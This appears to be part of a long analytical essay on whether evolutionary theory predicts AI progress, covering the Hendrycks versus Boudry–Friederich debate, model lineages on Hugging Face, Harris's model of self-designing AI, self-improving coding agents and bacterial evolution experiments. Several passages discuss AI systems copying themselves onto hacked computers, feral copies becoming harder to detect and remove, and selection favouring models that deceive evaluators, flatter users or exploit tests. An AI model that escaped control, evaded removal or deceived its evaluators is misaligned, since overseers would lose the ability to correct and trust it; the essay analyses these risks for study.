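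Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection, because the viruses copy themselves without mutating. AI models could be marginal for the same reason, since computers can copy them perfectly. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't explain whether new variants would come from copying errors or designers, or whether the changes would be small or large.

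They think the most important dimension is how much intelligent agents direct the process. The table compares four populations on this dimension and two related ones.

| Population | Main source of new variants | What decides which variants spread | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in the wild | Random mutation and borrowed genes | Survival and growth | Mostly from parent cells, some from other lineages |
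| Pedigree dogs | Random mutation and planned matings | Breeders | From two parents |
| Commercial AI models | Engineers, increasingly with AI help | Companies, customers and regulators | From many earlier systems at once |
| AI systems that copy themselves without supervision | Self-modification and borrowed code | Access to computing power and success at avoiding removal | Probably from copies and other software |

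Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who does the selecting, so they cover all of these except perhaps the last, which would still need some source of heritable differences. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses this broad sense of selection to establish that AI is under selection, then relies on a narrower one, blind selection, to conclude that AI will become selfish. Blind selection favours self-preservation almost everywhere, but dog breeders have produced obedient animals, often by killing or sterilising aggressive ones. AI companies likewise decide which systems to release, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

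Domestication here means only that humans control reproduction, so a domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality.

Even if humans lost control of AI, it would not necessarily evolve blindly. A system that understood its own design could plan its successors, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason why a superintelligent system would leave its future to trial and error. The most dramatic takeoff scenarios, in which AI redesigns itself within months, are therefore among the least Darwinian. That doesn't make them safer, since an AI could design its successors to serve goals that people would reject.

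Müller and colleagues expect borrowed code and designed improvements to make AI evolution faster than anything in biology, while Boudry and Friederich think these features make AI development less like evolution. Both can be right. A process that mixes many lineages and moves in large, planned steps can improve very quickly, and knowledge of ordinary natural selection is least helpful for predicting such a process.

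### Breeders get what they select for

Breeders can control reproduction completely and still get traits they did not want. In 1967 American potato breeders released the Lenape, a variety that made excellent crisps, and withdrew it a few years later because it contained unsafe amounts of a natural toxin. Poultry breeders who choose the best layers in shared cages can favour birds that do well by bullying their cage-mates. The geneticist William Muir avoided this by selecting whole cages for total output, and deaths fell sharply within a few generations.

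The hens are the more worrying comparison for AI, because a company that selects systems by their test scores can likewise favour ones that flatter users or exploit flaws in the tests, even when its selection isn't blind.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made risky technologies safer. Flying became much less dangerous while airlines competed for customers, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, which exposed serious security failures, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. But plane crashes are widely reported, and investigators can usually establish their cause. Customers can't punish an AI company for a failure that nobody notices or can trace to its product. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is more opaque than aircraft and has many more uses, though they doubt that either difference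 would favour selfishness in particular.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals fails for another reason, which is that breeders selected for traits such as milk yield that did not affect their ability to control the animal, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, the source of human control. This overstates the contrast, because breeders also selected for tameness, and HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research itself says that breeding made domesticated species more controllable. Boudry's counterexample is chess software, which has become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has no information about the people who run it and can act only on a board. An agent that can read its developers' email and run code is harder to control, even if it has no desire to escape.

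The PNAS paper also points out that developers have to judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour, as farmers judged plants before genetics. Suppose an AI agent fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks. A company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

The two sides come closest to a testable disagreement on deception. Müller and colleagues say language models already show deceptive skills under ordinary safety training. Boudry thinks much of this behaviour comes from the models' ability to continue a story, and that laboratories retrain any model that shows it. He argues that a Darwinian account would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Whether they could depends on how often developers catch them. If deceptive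 variants gain 10 percent more adoption and developers discard every one they detect, deception spreads only if developers detect fewer than about 9 percent of them in each generation. This low threshold is reassuring only if detection stays equally good. Each round of testing removes the deceptive variants that are easiest to detect, so those that remain are harder to find.

Control over AI is also more scattered than control over crops and livestock on most farms. Anyone can modify a model once its developer has published the weights. After the developer has selected for docility, a platform may select for engagement, or a criminal for skill at evading filters. Boudry answers that many farmers bred medieval crops without a central programme, and that varied breeders should produce varied AI systems instead of a single selfish type. He also insists that a system bred by criminals still serves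 human purposes, but that matters less for predicting which traits will spread than for deciding whom to blame.

### Family trees of real models

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download AI models, has the best public records of how models descend from one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and linked fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular purpose) to their parents. It compared traits that developers list when they publish a model, such as its licence and languages. Models in the same family shared more of these traits, which suggests a kind of inheritance.

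Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models tend to be more alike than parent and child, and they describe the mutations as fast and directed. Random mutation would tend to produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each offspring changes ten at random. Parent and child then share 90 traits, but two siblings share only about 81, because their changes are independent. If the siblings instead make eight of their ten changes in common, they share 96 traits with each other and 90 with their parent.

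Models don't always change in the direction the original developer wanted. Licences drifted towards more permissive terms, often violating the parent model's licence. Models that handled several languages tended to have English-only descendants, and documentation became shorter and more standardised. The licence changes support the claim that the original developer loses control once others can copy a model. None of these traits is a capability, so the study can't show whether descendants became more capable.

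The lineages that people use are also short. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, models with further general training for 16 percent, and compressed versions for 4 percent. Only 7 percent of downloads went to models that developers had modified in two or more rounds. Gradual selection of the kind that produced eyes and wings needs many generations. The large AI companies have longer lineages, but each flagship model inherits mainly code, data and know-how from the last, and engineers choose these deliberately.

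On this evidence, open AI development is closer to plant breeding by thousands of gardeners than to Tierra. Many people do the selecting, as the PNAS paper says, and they direct the changes, as Boudry and Friederich say.

### How close is the ecosystem scenario?

Boudry's response to the paper, *Domesticated, not feral* (PNAS, 2026), agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but called the authors' assessment of how close it is "overstated". They replied on July 2, citing two studies as evidence that the danger is near. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, language models broke into computers through security flaws and copied themselves onto them. The original paper had been more cautious, saying that known agents were not capable of full self-replication.

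The studies matter because self-copying was the most obvious missing condition. But to leave many generations, a system that copies itself in an experiment would still have to keep finding and paying for computing power and survive attempts to delete it. Its copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. The authors accept that the reported self-copying did not result from evolution, and argue only that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

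They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that when opinions range up to the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome in that range. This may be a good rule for regulators, but forecasters can't use it to estimate probabilities, and a forecast that treated the worst outcome as the expected one would usually be wrong.

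*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) offers a more practical way to judge how close the scenario is. It proposes checking whether a system can start new instances of itself, whether it can modify its prompts, memories or tools, whether these persist in the new instances, whether anything selects among the results, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as browsers and cloud servers. An agent that keeps notes, rewrites its own instructions and browses the web already has several of these properties, but it lacks the first if a person must start every new instance.

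If AI systems did go feral, attempts to remove them would select for copies that are hard to detect. Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running, one in a thousand is hard to detect, and each clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-detect ones. After two clean-ups, only about 350 copies remain, but 71 percent of them are hard to detect. If they multiply again, the next clean-up will remove a much smaller share of them. Müller and colleagues compare this to how antibiotics promote resistance.

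Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape and reproduce, but he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning, and obedient AI systems could help hunt the escaped ones. He thinks a rogue system could win only if an extremely fast takeoff left defenders no time to respond, and he considers that implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But that pattern comes from hosts and parasites that have had time to adapt to each other, so it can't rule out a fast takeoff, which would leave people little time to adapt.

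A commenter on Boudry's essay added that feral dogs differ from wolves because thousands of years of breeding still constrain them. An escaped AI would similarly begin with whatever docility its developers had trained into it. How long the docility would last depends on how many resources or copies the system would lose by being docile, and on how easily it can modify itself.

### Humans and AI as one individual

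The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers whether people and AI could come to reproduce together. Biologists call such a change a transition in individuality. The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria, and now neither the cell nor the mitochondrion can reproduce without the other. This was an egalitarian transition, meaning that the partners were unrelated. In a fraternal transition, relatives combine, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms.

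Selection cannot act on two partners as a unit while they reproduce separately. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that an outside structure can let them reproduce together. In an experiment from his laboratory, researchers put red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. Every two days they kept the 30 communities with the most even mixture, which looked yellow, and used each to start two new ones. Yellow communities were still present after 35 rounds, but when the researchers chose communities at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over everywhere. The wells and transfers let the bacteria reproduce as a pair, which they had no mechanism to do on their own.

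Rainey thinks social rules could serve the same function as the wells. If society required everyone to carry an AI device, and parents passed their device's algorithms on to their children's devices, each child would inherit both genes and an AI from the same family. Families with more successful combinations would leave more descendants. In time, selection could make people and their AIs so dependent on each other that the rule was no longer necessary. Rainey thinks such a transition could happen soon and worries about deliberate manipulation.

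Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds that AI differs from the bacteria in our cells because one of the partners made the other. Products of a lineage usually remain part of it, as language and tools have done. But a few cancers have become independent lineages, including one that has spread from dog to dog for thousands of years. Rainey describes three routes by which AI could affect human individuality:

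- In the first, large AI systems persist and improve through retraining but do not reproduce. They change which humans succeed, for instance by influencing decisions and communication. The human–AI combination does not reproduce.
- In the second, AI systems form reproducing lineages of their own and enter partnerships with people. This could give rise to a combination that reproduces.
- In the third, parents pass AI on to children as part of their development, much as they pass on language. This could also produce a reproducing combination.

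Today's language models are on the first route. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can change a population even if its members never reproduce. If so, the first route could also involve Darwinian evolution, though it would still not create a new individual with offspring. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) points to growing dependence between people and AI. The German science news service idw lists early signs, such as AI's influence on whom people meet and what jobs they get, but also calls the idea speculative.

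The routes that produce a reproducing unit require families to differ in the AI they pass on. If everyone uses the same three or four assistants, and companies replace them every few months, children's AI will resemble their classmates' more than the AI their parents grew up with. There would then be almost no inherited differences between families for selection to act on. Personal AI systems with decades of family memories would come closer to what Rainey's argument requires, but even those would take several human generations to show an effect.

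### What each view predicts about progress

If Hendrycks is right, competition should keep progress fast, and abilities that buyers can measure should improve sooner than qualities they can't, such as honesty. Harris's theorem about rising fitness is consistent with this, since it concerns whatever wins resources. Forecasters should then expect test scores to improve faster than real usefulness, and companies to hand more decisions to AI as soon as doing so gives them an advantage.

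Müller and colleagues' view implies that until AI systems can evolve on their own, progress depends on what developers build, and the usual trends in computing power and research effort apply. After that, populations of deployed agents could change without a new training run, so a forecast based on training runs would miss the change. But the agents might not get better at science or engineering, because selection in an ecosystem rewards spreading. Tierra's parasites, for example, spread by becoming simpler. An ecosystem of AI systems could therefore become hardier and more difficult to remove without its intelligence growing much faster.

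In Boudry and Friederich's view, developers, customers and regulators direct AI progress, and it can jump when an engineer finds a better design. If they are right, growth models would need little correction, because these models already represent deliberate research. If AI systems take over that research, they will also choose among designs with foresight, so evolutionary theory would have even less to add as the takeoff went on.

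Rainey's account has the least bearing on a takeoff that lasts years, because a true transition in individuality would proceed at the pace of human generations, or at least of families, unless AI lineages began to reproduce on their own. The account also suggests that people could become steadily more dependent on AI even if models stopped improving, and that forecasters should measure what humans and AI can do together as well as what AI can do alone.

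Records of descent could help decide between the breeder and ecosystem views. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to log the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and adapters. For each change that became common among deployed agents, an auditor could then check whether a developer approved it before it spread or discovered it afterwards. If the share discovered afterwards grew, that would suggest that the environment was taking over selection. If it stayed near zero even as agents made more of their own copies, the breeder view would remain the better model.

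## Would AI systems that design their successors grow more capable?

A line of AI systems improves only if some new designs are better than the old ones and the better designs get more resources, no matter who does the selecting. In April 2026 Harris worked out when this would happen if AI systems wrote their own successors, in the most direct attempt so far to adapt evolutionary mathematics to recursive self-improvement. He finds that fitness can fall to zero, but that it is certain to rise to the highest reachable level if fitness has a ceiling and every program has some chance of leaving a permanent copy of itself.

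### Selection and the average

Harris starts from the Price equation, which George Price developed around 1970. It tracks the average of any trait z from one generation to the next:

Δz = Cov(f, z)/F + D

Here f is the fitness of each variant and F is the average fitness. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more offspring. D is the average difference between offspring and their parents, with each parent counted once for every offspring it leaves. In organisms, D comes from mutation.

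Fisher's theorem is the special case in which the trait is fitness and D is zero. The covariance is then the variance in fitness. If half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the fitter half produces three-quarters of the offspring, and average fitness rises from 2 to 2.5.

Over the next two generations, the average rises to 2.8 and then to 2.93. The gains shrink because selection reduces the variation it acts on. The average can never pass 3, the value of the best variant, because selection only spreads existing variants. Any improvement beyond that has to come from D.

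For the fitness of organisms, D is usually negative, because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. If the offspring of the fitter half had an average fitness of 2 instead of 3, D would be −0.75, and average fitness would fall from 2 to 1.75 even though selection was as strong as before. For AI systems that design their successors, D measures how good they are at design, and it could be large and positive or large and negative. The Price equation holds for any value of D, so a forecaster can't use it to predict whether D will be positive.

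### Survival of the flattest

Frequent mutation also changes which variants spread. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape, where each point is a possible genotype and its height is that genotype's fitness. Most offspring of an organism at the top of a narrow peak land on the slopes below, while most offspring of one at the top of a lower, broader hill stay near the top. If mutations are large or frequent enough, the population on the lower hill grows faster, an effect known as survival of the flattest.

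Harris gives a formula for a peak with the shape of a bell curve. The growth rate that a population on the peak can sustain is

L = H · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

H is the height of the peak, and d is the number of dimensions in which offspring can differ from their parents. The ratio ν (nu) is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the square of the peak's width. With ten dimensions and ν at 0.5, the fraction in brackets is one half, and its fifth power is 1/32, so the population sustains only 1/32 of the peak's height. Doubling the width cuts ν to 0.125, and the population then sustains about 17 percent of the height. The wider peak therefore wins if it is more than about 18 percent as high as the narrow one. With a single dimension it would have to be 84 percent as high, so flatness matters more when offspring can differ from their parents in many dimensions.

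*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) tested the prediction with two populations of a virus that infects livestock. The researchers kept both under the same laboratory conditions for about 100 generations, then estimated the fitness of 1,000 clones from each. Population A contained the fittest clones but also many poor ones, while population B clustered around middling values. A won when the two competed without added chemicals. When the researchers added a chemical that causes mutations, B did better as the dose rose and eventually won. A second chemical also shifted the competition towards B. The team also bred 24 lines from each population with as little selection as possible, and estimated that a harmful mutation reduced fitness about seven times as much in A as in B.

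The effect also appears in software. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, networks copied themselves with a high mutation rate, and the share of their possible mutations that were lethal fell over time.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* objects to treating "flattest" as the opposite of "fittest", arguing that resistance to mutation is a component of fitness just as replication speed is. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what a forecast of rising fitness means. Harris uses "fitness" for immediate reproduction only, so he needs a separate measure of how well a program's descendants do.

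The formula assumes random mutations with no preferred direction, so it doesn't apply to AI, though its underlying point does. If a top-scoring AI system is so intricate that most attempts to modify it fail, a simpler system that is easier to build on could end up with more descendants.

### A tree of designs

Harris replaces the landscape with an infinite tree in which each node is a program and its branches lead to the successors it might propose. The process never returns to an earlier program. The number of different programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, though nearly all of these programs would crash or do nothing. The programs determine how likely each branch is, while humans control fitness by allocating computing power.

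In this model, a program's lineage exponent measures its long-run success. It is the average factor by which the program's whole line of descendants grows per generation over the long run, calculated as the geometric mean across generations of the descendants' average fitness in each generation.

For example, suppose program A has fitness 4 but is a poor designer, so that all of its descendants have fitness 1.5. Program B has fitness 2, and so do all of its descendants. Each starts with one unit of computing power.

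| Generation | A's line | B's line | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 16 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 154 | 1,024 | 1.93 |

A's line has an exponent of 1.5 and B's has an exponent of 2, so B's line eventually wins even though B had half of A's fitness. Someone who saw only the first generation would have predicted that A's line would win. Average fitness drops sharply and then recovers only towards 2, so it never returns to its starting level.

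A line of programs grows according to the geometric mean of its fitness across generations, so bad generations slow it disproportionately. If the fitness of every program in a line alternates between 1 and 4 from one generation to the next, the line grows 1,024-fold in ten generations. If half the programs in each generation have fitness 1 and half have fitness 4, it grows about 9,500-fold. In this model, developers who keep several designs running therefore do better than developers who replace everything with one new design each time, even if their designs are no better on average.

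A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. Harris calls the result "winnowing". If every exponent settles to a definite value, any program whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually loses its share of the population, even if it does well for a while.

### When fitness falls and when it converges

The structure of the tree doesn't guarantee that fitness will rise. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program has only one possible successor, and each successor is worse than its parent. A capable AI could design something worse than itself by mistake, or because a temporary loss of fitness may be a necessary step towards a better design.

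A condition called η-locking rules out a lasting decline. It requires each program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has a ceiling, average fitness converges to the highest value that any design in the tree reaches or approaches. Suppose 10 percent of A's successors are locked copies of A. These copies have 0.4 units of computing power in the first generation and four times as much in each later one. By the fourth generation they have 25.6 units, or 48 percent of the total, and by the tenth they have 99 percent. Average fitness now approaches 4 instead of 2.

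A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires each program to have a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees that the geometric mean of average fitness is at least η times the maximum. If η is 0.1 and the maximum is 4, the guaranteed minimum is 0.4, well below what even A's poor line sustained without the condition.

The maximum in the convergence theorem is only the best design that these programs would ever propose, which could be far from the best possible one. Locked copies also take over the whole population in the long run. Once there is little fitness left to gain, a program that devotes nine-tenths of its successors to experiments loses to its own locked copy, so hardly any computing power ends up going to new designs.

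Ability could keep growing even if fitness has a ceiling. In another of Harris's examples, successive designs have fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1. Each design could be more capable than the last, but each improvement would bring a smaller reward. The mathematical guarantee is weakest if fitness has no ceiling. Locking then ensures only that average fitness will reach arbitrarily high levels from time to time, and a large share of the programs can still have almost no fitness.

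Harris's result that selection favours both real ability and deception of evaluators becomes stronger under the same conditions. If the two evolve independently and fitness is the sum of their contributions, both rise to their maximum. Suppose ability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3. The population's fitness then ends up near 13, and a fully capable honest program, with a fitness of 10, is outcompeted. This would not happen if evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough to remove the advantage of deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined computational task instead of by human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the test, but there would be no selection specifically for fooling people.

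### What the model leaves out

Harris acknowledges that he simplified a great deal. His programs don't communicate, and each successor has only one parent, so two lines can never merge or borrow each other's code. Real developers borrow constantly. If B's descendants could copy whatever gave A its fitness of 4, A's line might die out while its best idea spread through B's. The lineage exponent would then predict which family of programs survives but could badly underestimate how fit the survivors are.

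A program in the model also has the same fitness whatever its rivals do, and it doesn't adapt its designs to them. This matters most for the locked copies, which drive the convergence result. A copy of a 2023 language model works as it did in 2023, but few companies would still give it the same computing power, because better models are available. If fitness depends on the competition, there may be no maximum fitness to converge to. Suppose program X takes customers from Y, Y takes them from Z, and Z takes them from X. The three could replace one another in turn indefinitely, without any of them improving.

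The theorem also doesn't specify how quickly average fitness approaches its final level, even in generations. The time could vary widely. A design that starts with 1 percent of the computing power needs about 460 generations to reach half if it grows 1 percent faster per generation than everything else, but only about seven if it grows twice as fast. As with the human jump, turning generations into dates also requires knowing how long an AI generation lasts.

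Some systems don't have clear generations to count. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent that rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### Software that evolves software

Several existing systems improve programs by variation and selection, and they give some idea of how large D can be. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is one of the best known. It keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. A language model modifies some of the better programs, and an evaluator, normally supplied by the user, scores the results. Only correct programs with high scores join the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), and AlphaEvolve maintains variety with techniques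 such as separate "islands" of programs. Keeping good programs in the population serves much the same purpose as locking, because one bad round of changes can't destroy the best solution so far.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has found better algorithms for data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design, among other tasks. Google DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's improvements cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1 percent. This is literally recursive self-improvement, though the gain is small.

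The search also needs a lot of human work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months learning which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In Harris's terms, they were working out how to define fitness, which he takes as given in his model. The method is easier to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

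AlphaEvolve usually improves solutions to a user's problem, while the language model that proposes the changes stays the same. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searches for improvements to the program that makes the changes. It is named after a theoretical design by computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which would rewrite itself only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

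The system began with one simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent analysed its own failures and changed its own code. Every new agent that could still edit code went into the archive. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Most of the improvements were practical, such as viewing a file by line numbers or making several attempts and choosing the best.

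The experiment also illustrates two of Harris's points. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest version, the system made very little progress, because one bad change made later ones harder. This setup resembles the chain in which every program has only one successor.

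In another comparison, the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents, and the gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that agents in the full system became better at modifying agents, though it comes from a small number of runs. The full system was still finding better agents after round 56, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving in a longer run. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and they describe the cost of using the language model as significant.

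### The successors of 2026

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search chooses which agent to modify. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the machine estimates an agent's potential from the combined performance of all its descendants. This resembles Harris's lineage exponent, but the exponent describes an infinite future that nobody can observe, while the machine has to estimate potential from a few descendants and their test results.

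*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a way for lines to learn from one another. An agent that failed a task can study how an agent from another line attempted it and adapt what worked to its own code. Agents can also compare their own attempts at different tasks to find recurring weaknesses. The team ran this system and the Huxley version with the same language model and the same number of tests and modifications. The table shows the results in percent, alongside the 2025 scores. The 2026 scores come from sets of 60 tasks.

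| System | SWE-bench, start and end | Polyglot, start and end | Length of SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0 → 50.0 | 14.2 → 30.7 | about 2 weeks |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 68.3 → 73.3 | 50.8 → 77.9 | 93 hours |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 68.3 → 78.3 | 50.8 → 93.2 | 96 hours |

Each of the 2026 runs used eight H100 graphics processors, and a run of the Mendel system on SWE-bench took about 770 processor-hours. This is little compute compared with training a leading model, but it was enough to limit how often the researchers could repeat the experiment.

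When the researchers removed learning between lines, the final Polyglot score fell from 93.2 to 74.6 percent, a drop equal to 44 percent of the total gain. If that is right, Harris leaves out a large effect by assuming that lines don't communicate. But the reduced system also scored below the Huxley version, which reached 77.9 percent without either of the new methods. That difference is only about two of the 60 tasks, so it is probably noise, and the true effect of communication could be several points larger or smaller than the experiment suggests.

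The gains were also smaller on other tests. Without further modification, the Mendel agent that had gained 42 points on Polyglot gained 10 on a harder version of SWE-bench and 13 on a multilingual one. The Huxley agent gained 27 points on Polyglot but lost 3 on the harder test and gained 2 on the multilingual one. Some of the improvement was therefore in general software engineering skill, and the rest was specific to the test used to select which agents reproduced. This is expected if selection raises fitness but raises ability only as far as the test measures it.

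A score of 93 percent also leaves little room for improvement, so Polyglot could not show an acceleration even if one were under way. On SWE-bench, where there was more room, Liu and colleagues report a gain of 10 points after 24 modifications, too few to show whether progress was levelling off.

Better language models may have contributed more than the evolutionary search did. The agents of 2026 started at 68.3 percent on SWE-bench, above the 50 percent that the Darwin Gödel Machine had reached after two weeks. The comparison is rough, because the starting agents and some of the tasks may have differed. The language model inside each of these systems stayed frozen throughout the run, so the search improved only the tools and working methods around it, and there is probably a limit to how much those can add.

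Another fixed part of the Darwin Gödel Machine was the human-written procedure for turning an agent's failures into instructions for its next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made this procedure editable too. The agents added features such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. Agents that had developed these methods while working on paper reviews and reward design for robots could then produce better agents for grading mathematics. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improved way of making changes rather than from skill at the earlier tasks. In Price equation terms, the system had learned to raise D. The researchers say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, since the language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

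Letting such a system rewrite the code that trains its language model would matter more for a takeoff. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this for later work because training is expensive. The system would no longer be limited by a frozen model, but each generation would require a training run. The search can now try a new version every few hours, but each version might then take weeks or months, unless experiments on small models reliably predicted the results for large ones.

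## Can evolutionary patterns predict pace and timing?

Harris's theorems concern where a population of designs ends up, not how long it takes to get there. Biologists have tried to predict the pace of evolution, and the best test comes from an experiment on bacteria that Richard Lenski began in 1988. The bacteria improved at a predictable rate for decades, but nobody could have predicted when one population would evolve the ability to live on a new food.

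### Twelve populations of bacteria

Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain, and his team has kept them on the same low-glucose diet ever since. Each day a researcher moves one-hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria double six or seven times before the glucose runs out. The team freezes samples every 500 generations so that researchers can thaw them years later and let the bacteria compete with their descendants.

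In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for the average fitness of the populations over 50,000 generations. Both curves rise quickly and then slow down. One is a hyperbola, which approaches a ceiling of about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness. The other is a power law, which has no ceiling:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. By this formula, the bacteria needed about 14,000 generations, or just under six years, to become 1.5 times as fit as their ancestor. They would need about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years, to become twice as fit. When the team fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately and the hyperbola underestimated it.

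In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested the curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions involving nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 percent and the power law a gain of 3.9 percent. The bacteria gained 5.1 percent, so both curves underestimated the gain, though the power law was closer.

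The power law describes an average under constant conditions. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, fitness rose in steps for roughly the first 2,000 generations because single mutations had large effects. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found that the power law fits only slightly better than the hyperbola across all the measurements together, accounting for 70.1 percent of the variation compared with 68.2 percent. They also found that the ranking of competitions depends on how fitness is defined. One of the roughly 900 competitions fell 261 places when they measured fitness per generation instead of per daily cycle.

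A good fit is also weak evidence about the cause. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) examined whether mutations in these bacteria help less when earlier mutations have already improved them. The slowing curve alone could not show whether they do, because models in which mutations don't directly interact can produce much the same shape. An AI forecaster who sees progress slow would have the same difficulty telling whether ideas were running out or something else had changed.

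The liquid in Lenski's flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. None of the twelve populations could live on it until about generation 31,000, when one began to and grew much larger. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population and found that later samples were more likely than earlier ones to evolve the ability again. Earlier mutations had apparently made the change more likely, but their effect couldn't be seen in the fitness curve. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the other eleven populations still couldn't use citrate after 30 years.

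Even after the event, nobody could estimate the usual waiting time well. If the chance of success per generation had been constant, a first success at generation 31,000 would be compatible with twelve populations taking, on average, anywhere from about 8,000 to 1.2 million generations to produce one.

The biologists Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde dispute that citrate use is inherently rare. In 2016 their laboratory selected for it directly and obtained dozens of citrate-using mutants, some within 12 generations. Their paper *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* argues that Lenski's starting strain lacks a working copy of a key gene, and that all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if he had chosen a different strain. If they are right, the wait was long because of the starting strain and the weak selection for citrate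 use. AI developers select for useful abilities much more directly than Lenski's experiment selected for citrate use, so waiting times from undirected evolution may greatly overestimate how long AI will take to gain an ability.

### Next season's influenza

Public health agencies have a use for forecasts of evolution. The World Health Organization recommends strains for the northern winter's influenza vaccine each February, because manufacturers need about six months to make it. The vaccine works better if the chosen strains resemble those common the following winter.

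In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that predicts how influenza evolves from one year to the next. They divided the H3N2 subtype into clades (branches of its family tree) and estimated each clade's fitness from its mutations. Mutations where antibodies attach to the virus raised the estimate because they help the virus escape immunity, while other mutations in the same protein lowered it because they tend to be harmful to the virus. A clade with a fitness advantage of f grows by a factor of e^f in a year, relative to its rivals. If f is 1, a clade that causes 20 percent of infections this year will cause about 40 percent next year. For clades that began with more than 15 percent of infections, the model correctly predicted 93 percent of the increases and 76 percent of the declines.

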